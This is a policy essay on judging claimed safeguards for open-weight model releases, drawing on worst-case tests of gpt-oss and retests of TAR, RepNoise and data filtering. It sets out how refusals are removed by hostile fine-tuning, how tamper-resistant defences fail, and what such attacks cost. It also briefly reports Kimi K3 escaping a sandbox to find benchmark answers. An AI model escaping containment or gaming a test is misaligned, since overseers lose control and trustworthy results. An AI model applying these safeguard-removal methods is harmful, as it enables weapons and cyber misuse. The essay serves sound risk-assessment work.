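# How policymakers should weigh claimed safeguards when deciding whether to release model weights

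## What a weight release gives away

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Amazon have all released open-weight models. Developers usually add safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as making weapons or breaking into computers, and they cite these safeguards when they argue that a release is safe. But anyone who has the weights can change the model, including its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Governments and companies therefore have to decide how much credit a safeguard deserves when the people it is meant to stop can tamper with it.

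### Holding a model and using one

Training a language model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting numbers are stored in a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy.

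Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a regional government might fine-tune one to work in a minority language. Fine-tuning works just as well for making a model stop refusing requests.

Most people who use an AI model never handle its weights. They type into an app, which sends the text to a company's computers, where the model runs and produces an answer. Software firms do the same through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines. In each case the company handles every request and can refuse it. Once a user downloads the weights and runs them privately, the company can no longer see or refuse the requests.

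People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because, strictly, open source also requires the training code and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition. The distinction matters little for safeguards, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

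### What open weights are good for, and who leads

Researchers can examine the inner workings of an open-weight model, test it for flaws and repeat each other's experiments. Hospitals and law firms can keep confidential data on their own machines. Groups that no company would serve can build what they need. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand making speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open models can also be cheaper. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of an autumn report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, puts the list price of a million tokens (word fragments) of output at $4.40 for the open GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. And since any firm can host an open model, no single supplier can dictate terms. Amazon (2026)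 said it published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026 because customers wanted this kind of control.

The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models overall and was 93 days behind. Ergo led the American field at 177 days. The gap also depends on the task. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on one public coding test, but scores only 13.1 to Fable's 72.6 on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks. Because open models are at the frontier for some kinds of work and well short of it for others, the overall lag is a poor guide to any particular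 danger.

### Which safeguards go out with the weights

How a weight release affects a safeguard depends mostly on where the safeguard is. System-level safeguards run around the model on the host's own computers, while model-level safeguards are part of the weights.

Filters are separate from the weights and run on the host's system. One program screens what the user sends, and another screens the model's reply before the user sees it. On a hosted service they work well, if not perfectly. Some developers bundle a filter with the downloaded weights, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, describes such add-ons as trivial to disable. It also says they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give other companies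 something to build into their products. So a developer who cites filters in support of a weight release is making a claim about people who mean well or who lack the skill to do harm.

A developer cannot monitor or ban people who run their own copies of its model. When it hosts the model itself, it can keep records, notice a customer who splits a forbidden project into innocent-looking pieces, and close the account. A cloud company that runs the open model can monitor its own customers, but the original developer cannot. Moonshot hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro and also offers the weights for download under the same name. Anyone reading a safety document for such a model should check which version each statement describes, since a true statement about monitoring may not apply to the download.

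Trained refusal ships with the weights. Developers show the model examples of declining harmful requests and reward it for doing the same, which changes the same weights that hold everything else it has learned. A downloaded copy will therefore refuse until someone trains the refusal away, which takes little money or expertise. Most users don't even need to do that, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced models on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that well-meaning users sometimes weaken refusal by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change. A developer's reported refusal rate describes the model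 as shipped and gives no information about altered copies.

Some developers go further and train the model to resist retraining. The effects of this tamper-resistant training are also contained in the released weights, so whoever downloads them decides how much effort to put into undoing it. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree, measured by how many examples and how much computing and skill someone needs to defeat the safeguard. In 2025 the British institute reported that the methods of the day could be defeated with dozens of examples in a matter of minutes. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a claim of tamper resistance unless it includes a figure for the effort required and describes who tried to defeat the safeguard.

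Filtering the training data leaves an adversary no safeguard to switch off. The developer removes material that teaches a hazardous skill, so the model never learns it and an adversary has to teach the skill instead of uncovering it. Bengio and colleagues and the British institute both regard filtering as one of the more promising protections for open weights, partly because it has held up better under hostile fine-tuning than defences added later. But sorting data on the scale of the web is expensive, filters make mistakes, and the method seems to do better at keeping out a broad field of knowledge than a narrow behaviour. After release, the developer also cannot control whether someone supplies the missing material.

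Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent recent case. Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown as a by-product of general training, and traced it to security material in the training text and to security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and reward. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed both and measured the effect on its own test, in which the model must turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack. The version trained with both solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent. The same result sounds more impressive when described as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 per cent, so the released version still scored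 nearly 48 points higher than its predecessor.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. But the comparison measures only how much skill the filter removed, and a regulator would also want to know how easily someone could restore it. Moonshot also said that it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. That is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do, and it could hold even if the filter had no effect.

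Developers often list licence terms alongside technical safeguards. The terms still formally apply after release, and they are the only safeguard here that leaves the developer some formal control, since it can sue. But many licences restrict little. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and gpt-oss have permissive licences that let people use, modify and sell the model, while the special conditions on Kimi K3 concern revenue and branding. Meta's Llama and Muse models do have rules on acceptable use. Courts have tested few of these terms, and a developer must find the offender before it can enforce them. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. A developer who cites a licence as a safeguard is claiming that users who can be found and sued will comply, but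 those users are probably not the main concern.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers of its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days it could still have decided to withhold them. If a customer had discovered that the model would help with something terrible, Moonshot could have added a filter that afternoon, retrained the model over the following weeks, or shut it off for everyone. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the files were on Hugging Face. Once they were available there, none of these remedies could reach every copy.

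Developers release weights openly so that people can copy them. People store the files, post them on other sites, fine-tune them and publish the results. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face figures. A flaw in the original passes into the products that people build on it. The original developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw has reason to keep the old file.

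A model's behavior can draw scrutiny after its weights are released, as happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the weights in July 2026. In August, Constantin reports, the model drew scrutiny for escaping a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could apply the lesson to its next model, but it could do nothing about the copies of K3 already on other people's machines.

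Some partial remedies exist. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which deters casual users and slows the spread. A developer can also release a safer and better replacement, so that most people stop using the old model. Both measures work on people who don't much care which version they have, but someone who wants the old model because it is dangerous will keep it or find it elsewhere.

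A developer that wrongly withholds its weights can publish them next month, with the loss of a month's benefit, but one that wrongly publishes them cannot take them back. How cautious developers should be is still an open question, since delay forgoes real benefits and most releases have done no catastrophic harm. But the evidence has to be gathered before the release, when the least of it is available.

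### The model as shipped, or as someone could make it

When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome often depends on who has to prove what. The party with the burden of proof must establish its claim or lose the decision, and the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. If doubt remains, the weights stay private when the developer has the burden and can be released when the regulator has it.

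Under either idea, the regulator still has to decide which version of the model the proof should cover. One possibility is the model as shipped, with its refusals intact, which is the version most people who download it will use. Evidence about this version is easy to produce, and developers already produce plenty of it. The other possibility is the model as an adversary could modify it. This requires worst-case testing, in which skilled testers strip out the safeguards, train the model for harmful tasks and measure what it can then do. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Much of the disagreement is about which of these groups should determine a release decision.

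Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are released affects which score a regulator should consider. The model scores 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test as shipped. An adversary with the weights would have at least that capability, since they could use the model unchanged. They could also push it past the unfiltered version's 90.5 per cent by training it on more hacking material than Moonshot used.

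## Judging the model as if its safeguards were gone

The strictest way to judge a weight release is to give the model's safeguards no credit and base the decision on worst-case testing. Some models would still pass, because they can't do much harm even when they refuse nothing. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models roughly this way before releasing them in August 2025.

### The argument

The case for the strict view goes like this:

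1. Some of the people who download a model can remove its safeguards.
2. One success is enough, because whoever succeeds can share the altered copy.
3. Nobody can recall the original weights or the altered copies.
4. So only the capability that remains after removal should count.

People can almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to its own model, gpt-oss, through further training. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general science questions. Tamper-resistant training still offered little protection by late 2025, when Casper said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on safeguards research, that the best methods withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most.

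The list leaves out the assumption that the people a regulator worries about will make or find an altered copy. That seems reasonable for someone planning a biological attack, who has a strong reason to seek one out. The assumption is weaker for petty fraud or harassment, where an offender may settle for what the standard model will do.

### One success in 500 attempts

Suppose each attempt to remove a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of success, and 500 people try. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. If each attempt had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 500 succeeded would still be about 39 per cent.

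Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't, because people copy each other's methods. In an extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the safeguard has a flaw anyone can exploit and a 99 per cent chance that it has no flaw. Each attempt still has a 1 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the 500 attempts succeeds is also only 1 per cent.

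Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Wallace and colleagues use a formula for overlapping attempts when they estimate how often a model would solve a hacking puzzle after many tries, and it can serve here too. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance that a single attempt works, k is the number of attempts, and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the attempts overlap more. For 500 attempts at 1 per cent each, with values of α picked purely for illustration, it gives:

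| α | Equivalent number of independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 106 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 1% |

Other features of real attempts push the chance of at least one success back up. Skill varies widely. If five of the 500 people are experts who always succeed and the rest never do, the average chance is still 1 per cent, but at least one success is certain. People also publish what worked, so later attempts start from a better position. And because the weights stay available, the attempts don't stop at 500. The 99 per cent figure shows how quickly small chances add up, but a regulator shouldn't use it as an estimate for any particular safeguard.

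### How many altered models people share

People have already removed trained refusal from models thousands of times, so the arithmetic is hardly needed for this safeguard. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original altered models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, from at least 1,055 producers. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on consumer hardware. Producers released an average of about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when automation removed most of the need for skill, and about 338 a month after that.

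Earlier counts vary with the method. Casper found some 7,000 altered models by searching Hugging Face for a term, which is a rough measure, since 10a Labs rejected 30 per cent of its own search hits as false positives. 10a Labs cites a September 2025 study by Sokhansanj that profiled 8,608. The 10a Labs count relies on one pass by an automated classifier, with no human check, and covers only one model-hosting site. It also stops in March 2026, so the total today is probably higher.

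Taking the copies down does not undo this. One account had published 936 of the repackaged copies before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere. But three accounts produced 52 per cent of all the repackaged copies, so acting against a few large distributors might slow the spread of the next model.

These figures support the claim that people share what they alter, but they are a poor measure of danger. About 41 per cent of the entries are small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (individual weights), a size that suits laptops. Many alterations are also incomplete. The models in Sokhansanj's study complied with only 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. 10a Labs examined 1,643 software projects that use altered models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

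Nearly all the models shared this way have had their refusals removed. Training a model to be better at something harmful costs much more than removing refusals, and a criminal group that pays for it has little reason to give the result away. The "one success is enough" argument is therefore strongest for removing refusals. When a group trains a model in harmful skills, the danger may come only from that group, although even one such group could do serious harm.

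### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that determined attackers would not use that version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) commits the company to testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could.

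The researchers played an adversary who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real adversaries would have. They covered biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, because they judged the model too weak in that area for extra training to matter.

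For biology, they removed the model's refusals, trained it to research questions with a web browser, and gave it specialist data and extra practice at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. They compared the result with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after hostile training | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
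|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | 20% | Above baseline | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | Below baseline | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Below baseline | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below baseline | Worse | Significantly better |

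On the long questions, the shipped model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts. A regulator who saw only the shipped model's score would have concluded that the model had no ability in the area.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The researchers also checked one of OpenAI's safeguards, which was to filter hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halve several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

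Hostile training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on a separate professional-level set, where its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that it scored three percentage points below o3 on that set. No model broke into any of five simulated networks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. More attempts could make up for some of these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 tries per puzzle would raise the success rate on the professional set to 75 per cent. They think a well-resourced attacker could manage that many while searching code offline, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

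Three outside reviewers assessed the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, adding training data on protocol errors and a new test that the model could not have seen. According to METR (2025), the review was narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days, METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI also excluded better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result. This leaves a serious gap, because only one such actor would need to succeed.

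OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model fell short of "High", the level in the company's Preparedness Framework at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. METR asked for clear criteria for that level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders know that gpt-oss fell short but not by how much.

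The company's second reason for release was that other open-weight models were already about as capable in biology. Under the strict view, that reason is irrelevant because only the model's own capability counts. The comparison also shifted during the study, when Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out and raised the level that gpt-oss had to exceed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

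The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was not a major new danger by the standards of August 2025. The researchers tried hard, and most of the imperfections in their comparisons exaggerated the model's lead over its open rivals, which had not been given hostile training. The study is weaker evidence that the altered model was safe in absolute terms, because that depends on thresholds that outsiders cannot examine.

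### Testing after gpt-oss

Other developers were slow to follow. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Casper said in late 2025 that research had shown that tampering was very effective, but there was still "a big adoption gap" in testing for it.

Evaluators now test closed models with some safeguards removed, too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the intended launch version of a closed OpenAI model and a "railfree" version without the usual refusals. If a developer can prepare such a version of a model whose weights will stay private, it can reasonably do so for a model whose weights it plans to release.

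Moonshot's published comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro partly shows what the model can do without safeguards, but nobody had deliberately trained the unfiltered version for harm. OpenAI could also point to gpt-oss's low absolute scores in cybersecurity, where it failed every simulated network. Moonshot used a different test, but a developer whose model, as shipped, turns four in five recent software flaws into working attacks would find it much harder to offer similar reassurance.

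### What a worst-case test can miss

A high score after hostile training proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Wallace and colleagues admit that they used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A developer that wants to release a model also has a motive to stop testing early.

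Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that the shipped model's score has the same problem to a greater degree, since it reflects no hostile effort at all. They can also ask testers to declare their effort in advance. Zhang proposes that developers describe the assumed adversary before testing, including its technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, much as medical researchers register a trial plan. A regulator could then reject a test whose adversary was too weak. In the gpt-oss study the effort was high, and each additional cyber method the researchers tried added at most four percentage points, which suggests they were near the limit of what 2025 methods could extract.

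Better methods will come, though, and people will be able to apply them to weights that have already been released. Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which more elaborate software around a model, including set-ups that divide the work among several agents, improved hacking performance. Somebody could also train an older model on material produced by a newer one. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models went from 27 to 76 per cent on hacking puzzles between August and November 2025. The jump shows how quickly a reassuring comparison with "the best closed model" goes out of date, but not how far a fixed set of weights can improve, because the two scores came from different models.

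The natural and sensible response is to require a safety margin, so that a model must score well below the dangerous level before its weights go out. But a margin wide enough to cover several years of new tools would block some models that would never become dangerous, and nobody has a good way to decide how wide it should be. People who hold the strict view accept this drawback because a mistaken release is permanent.

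### Whether the rule discourages better safeguards

If safeguards don't count in the release decision, a developer has less reason to improve them. The gpt-oss review is weak evidence of this. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers included mitigations, but the final scope covered only better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities and additional tests. METR still suggested one mitigation, with low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. The 14-day limit may explain that just as well. Developers also have commercial reasons to release a model that refuses ordinary abuse.

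A better reply from defenders of the strict view is that a worst-case test does reward some safeguards. If filtering the training data leaves a model without knowledge of a subject, and hostile training fails to restore it, the model will score low and the developer will get credit for the filtering. OpenAI's filtering earned no credit because it made no measurable difference. The incentive to build safeguards that last also grows with capability. A developer can release a model that is weak without safeguards, but once a model is dangerous without them, the developer can release it only with a safeguard that survives hostile training. Wallace and colleagues say that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace, and that safe releases will then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards certain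 tasks.

That reply doesn't cover safeguards that make misuse expensive but still possible. Suppose a developer raises the cost of restoring a dangerous skill from $1,000 to $500,000. Far fewer people could pay, but an adversary with the seven-figure budget assumed in the gpt-oss study still could. The worst-case score would not change, so the developer would get no credit for the safeguard.

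## Giving credit for safeguards that withstand tampering

A safeguard that raises the cost of acquiring a dangerous skill from $1,000 to $500,000 stops some people but not others. Critics of the strict view would therefore give a safeguard credit for as much tampering as it has survived in tests, and no more. Certifiers already rate safes this way. A TL-15 rating means a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use this comparison to argue that anyone offering a safeguard for open weights should describe the attacker it is meant to stop and test it against that attacker.

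This approach sets an achievable standard. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make the process laborious. That may be enough. If only a well-staffed state laboratory had the resources to restore the capabilities a safeguard removed, the safeguard would still keep the model's help from nearly everyone who needed it, because such a laboratory has its own specialists and would gain little from the model.

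### Stating resistance as a budget

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, calculated from one batch of examples. The number of steps alone is of little use to a regulator, because batches vary in size and a step takes more computing on a bigger model. Casper and colleagues point out that tokens, computing and effort are also possible measures, and that results from different studies are hard to compare. They call for common tests that cover more kinds of tampering, because researchers have mostly tried fine-tuning and other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards.

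A budget of skill, data, computing and time would tell a regulator more, and Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors supplies units for it. Three of its six attributes bear most directly on the cost of tampering:

| Tier | Skill with AI | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses existing apps | Under $1,000 | Under a day |
| 2 | Runs a private copy | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week |
| 3 | Builds software around a model | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month |
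| 4 | Changes the weights | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months |
| 5 | Extends what the field can do | Over $10 million | Over six months |

The other attributes are knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, and infrastructure (equipment, computing and data). An adversary can rank high on one attribute and low on another. For example, a graduate student in machine learning may be able to change a model's weights but have only $500 to spend. The adversary in the gpt-oss study, with a seven-figure budget, would be in the fourth tier for both skill and money.

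Few developers describe their adversaries this closely. Zhang reviewed the published safety frameworks of twelve developers in April 2026. Magic, a coding-model company, gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no description.

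FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading hosted models. An attacker could get past the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A regulator deciding on a weight release needs this kind of estimate even more, because a developer can quickly repair a weak safeguard on a hosted model but not on weights that are already released.

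A serious objection to budgets is that they describe the person who breaks the safeguard, but other people can then download the result. Most people who want a model without trained refusal can already get one this way. People are less likely to share a model with its filtered knowledge restored, but if one biology start-up did so, everyone else could download that too. A regulator should therefore base the budget on the resources of the best-equipped person likely to publish a modified model, as well as those of the criminals it worries about.

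### Training a model to resist retraining

One way to make tampering harder is to train the model so that later harmful training fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, called TAR (tamper attack resistance). Other researchers later examined a version based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

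TAR has two stages. The developer first trains the model so that text about weapons produces random activity inside it, while ordinary text produces much the same activity as before. The model then can't use what it learned about weapons. In the second stage, the developer simulates hostile fine-tuning, checks whether the dangerous knowledge comes back, and adjusts the weights to make such fine-tuning less effective.

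Tamirisa and colleagues measured the result with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards. The TAR model scored about 25 per cent on biology, the score expected from guessing, since each question has four options. They then tried 28 fine-tuning attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps, and reported good average resistance. They concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand testing as rigorous as theirs.

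### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google reran three of the attacks on the published TAR model using the original code. Because fine-tuning is partly random, they ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, the best attempt at each of the three reached more than 60 per cent, close to the score of the original Llama model. The reported figures were accurate in that they fell within the range of the new results, but repeating the same attack a few times was enough to break the defence.

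The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used one, and again when they slightly adjusted the settings. For the first version of TAR, changing the test format was enough to raise the model's score without any retraining. The standard test looks only at which of the four answer letters the model rates most likely. When the team put the questions in the form of a chat and had people or another AI model read the full answers, the score rose from about 25 to over 45 per cent.

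TAR's developers released a second version that closed this gap, but it overreacted to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR reduced the model's ability on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had covered, and that the protected model answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

The team also retested RepNoise, a related defence. Rosati and colleagues had applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so an attack came out the same way every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times at each of three training intensities. At two of those intensities, the worst run left the model about as harmful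 as one with no defence.

The most revealing tests used harmless training data. Fine-tuning RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples largely brought back the harmful answers, and fine-tuning TAR on biology text it was meant to retain restored much of its score on hazardous biology. Text without the hazardous facts can't have taught them, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The methods had only hidden the information that their developers described them as removing or "unlearning".

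Averages can hide a failure as well. Of the 28 attacks in the TAR study, 20 used the same approach on the same biology text with different settings. Two others used a technique that Tamirisa and colleagues reported largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks had left the score at 25 per cent and two had raised it to 60. The average would be 27.5 per cent, which looks like success, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

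A regulator reading a claim of tamper resistance should look for the safeguard's worst result and ask how often the testers repeated each attack. An attack that costs $50 and works one time in five costs about $250 per success, so one failed attempt at $50 is poor evidence that the safeguard would stop someone with $250. The regulator should also ask for an inexpensive test that trains the model on harmless data, which helps show whether the safeguard removed the knowledge or only hid it.

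It also matters who did the testing. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but even the best defences last only several hundred steps when a separate team attacks them. More recently, *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard attacks and tests, found that current defences added after the main training largely failed. It also compared chat-trained models with the raw versions they came from. The chat-trained models seemed more resistant in one of the two families, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and less resistant in the other, so a result for one family may not hold for another. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that even simple methods could defeat such defences.

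### Leaving the knowledge out

The other main defence is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. They searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed. The strictest filter removed the rest. A milder one, used for the last phase of training, had a small AI classifier check the suspicious documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

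The researchers had to fix the test before measuring the effect, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the public biology questions. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model cannot compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability outside biology.

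The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The models showed substantial resistance for about 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, a test that RepNoise and TAR had failed, did not restore the models' hazardous biology knowledge.

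The step count makes the advance over earlier tests look larger than it was. With 16 examples in each batch, 10,000 steps used about 160,000 examples. That is only 2.5 times the 64,000 used in most of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR, which lasted 1,000 steps with 64 examples in each batch.

*Deep Ignorance* has other limits as a guide to current releases. The team that developed the defence also tested it. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the public biology questions, so all the models were weak even for their size. None had the further training that makes a model useful as a chatbot or agent. The questions tested knowledge related to biological weapons, which falls well short of the ability to make them.

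Filtering has also failed on a larger model, gpt-oss, where OpenAI's filter made no measurable difference in biology. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. They add that larger models, which learn more from each example, might need more extensive filtering, and that a model might infer dangerous facts from innocuous ones. If either is true, a result at 7 billion parameters would overstate how well filtering works on a frontier model.

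### Supplying what the filter removed

Filtering keeps facts out of a model, but a user can supply them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well with the abstract. The researchers then added a second defence, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. This stopped the models from using the abstracts until the researchers also fine-tuned the models. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and facts supplied in the prompt.

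How much this matters depends on what the user can find. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone with a search tool could read the documents without the model's help. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even if it could search the whole web. Nobody had tested this on large models when they wrote.

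The open-book test also made the attacker's task easier than a real project would be, because each question came with the one passage that answered it. A real attacker would need many sources and the judgement to choose among them. So filtering probably gives some protection against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, but very little against someone who already has the right papers. It is also likely to work less well for hazards that a few public documents explain clearly.

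### What the tampering costs

The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about biological risk, puts the cost at around $200. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. On Zhang's scale, the *Deep Ignorance* attack would require only the lowest tier of both money and time. Only the skill requirement, which is in the fourth tier, would keep many people out, and AI agents that can do the engineering are weakening that barrier. Automation has already reduced the skill needed to remove refusals.

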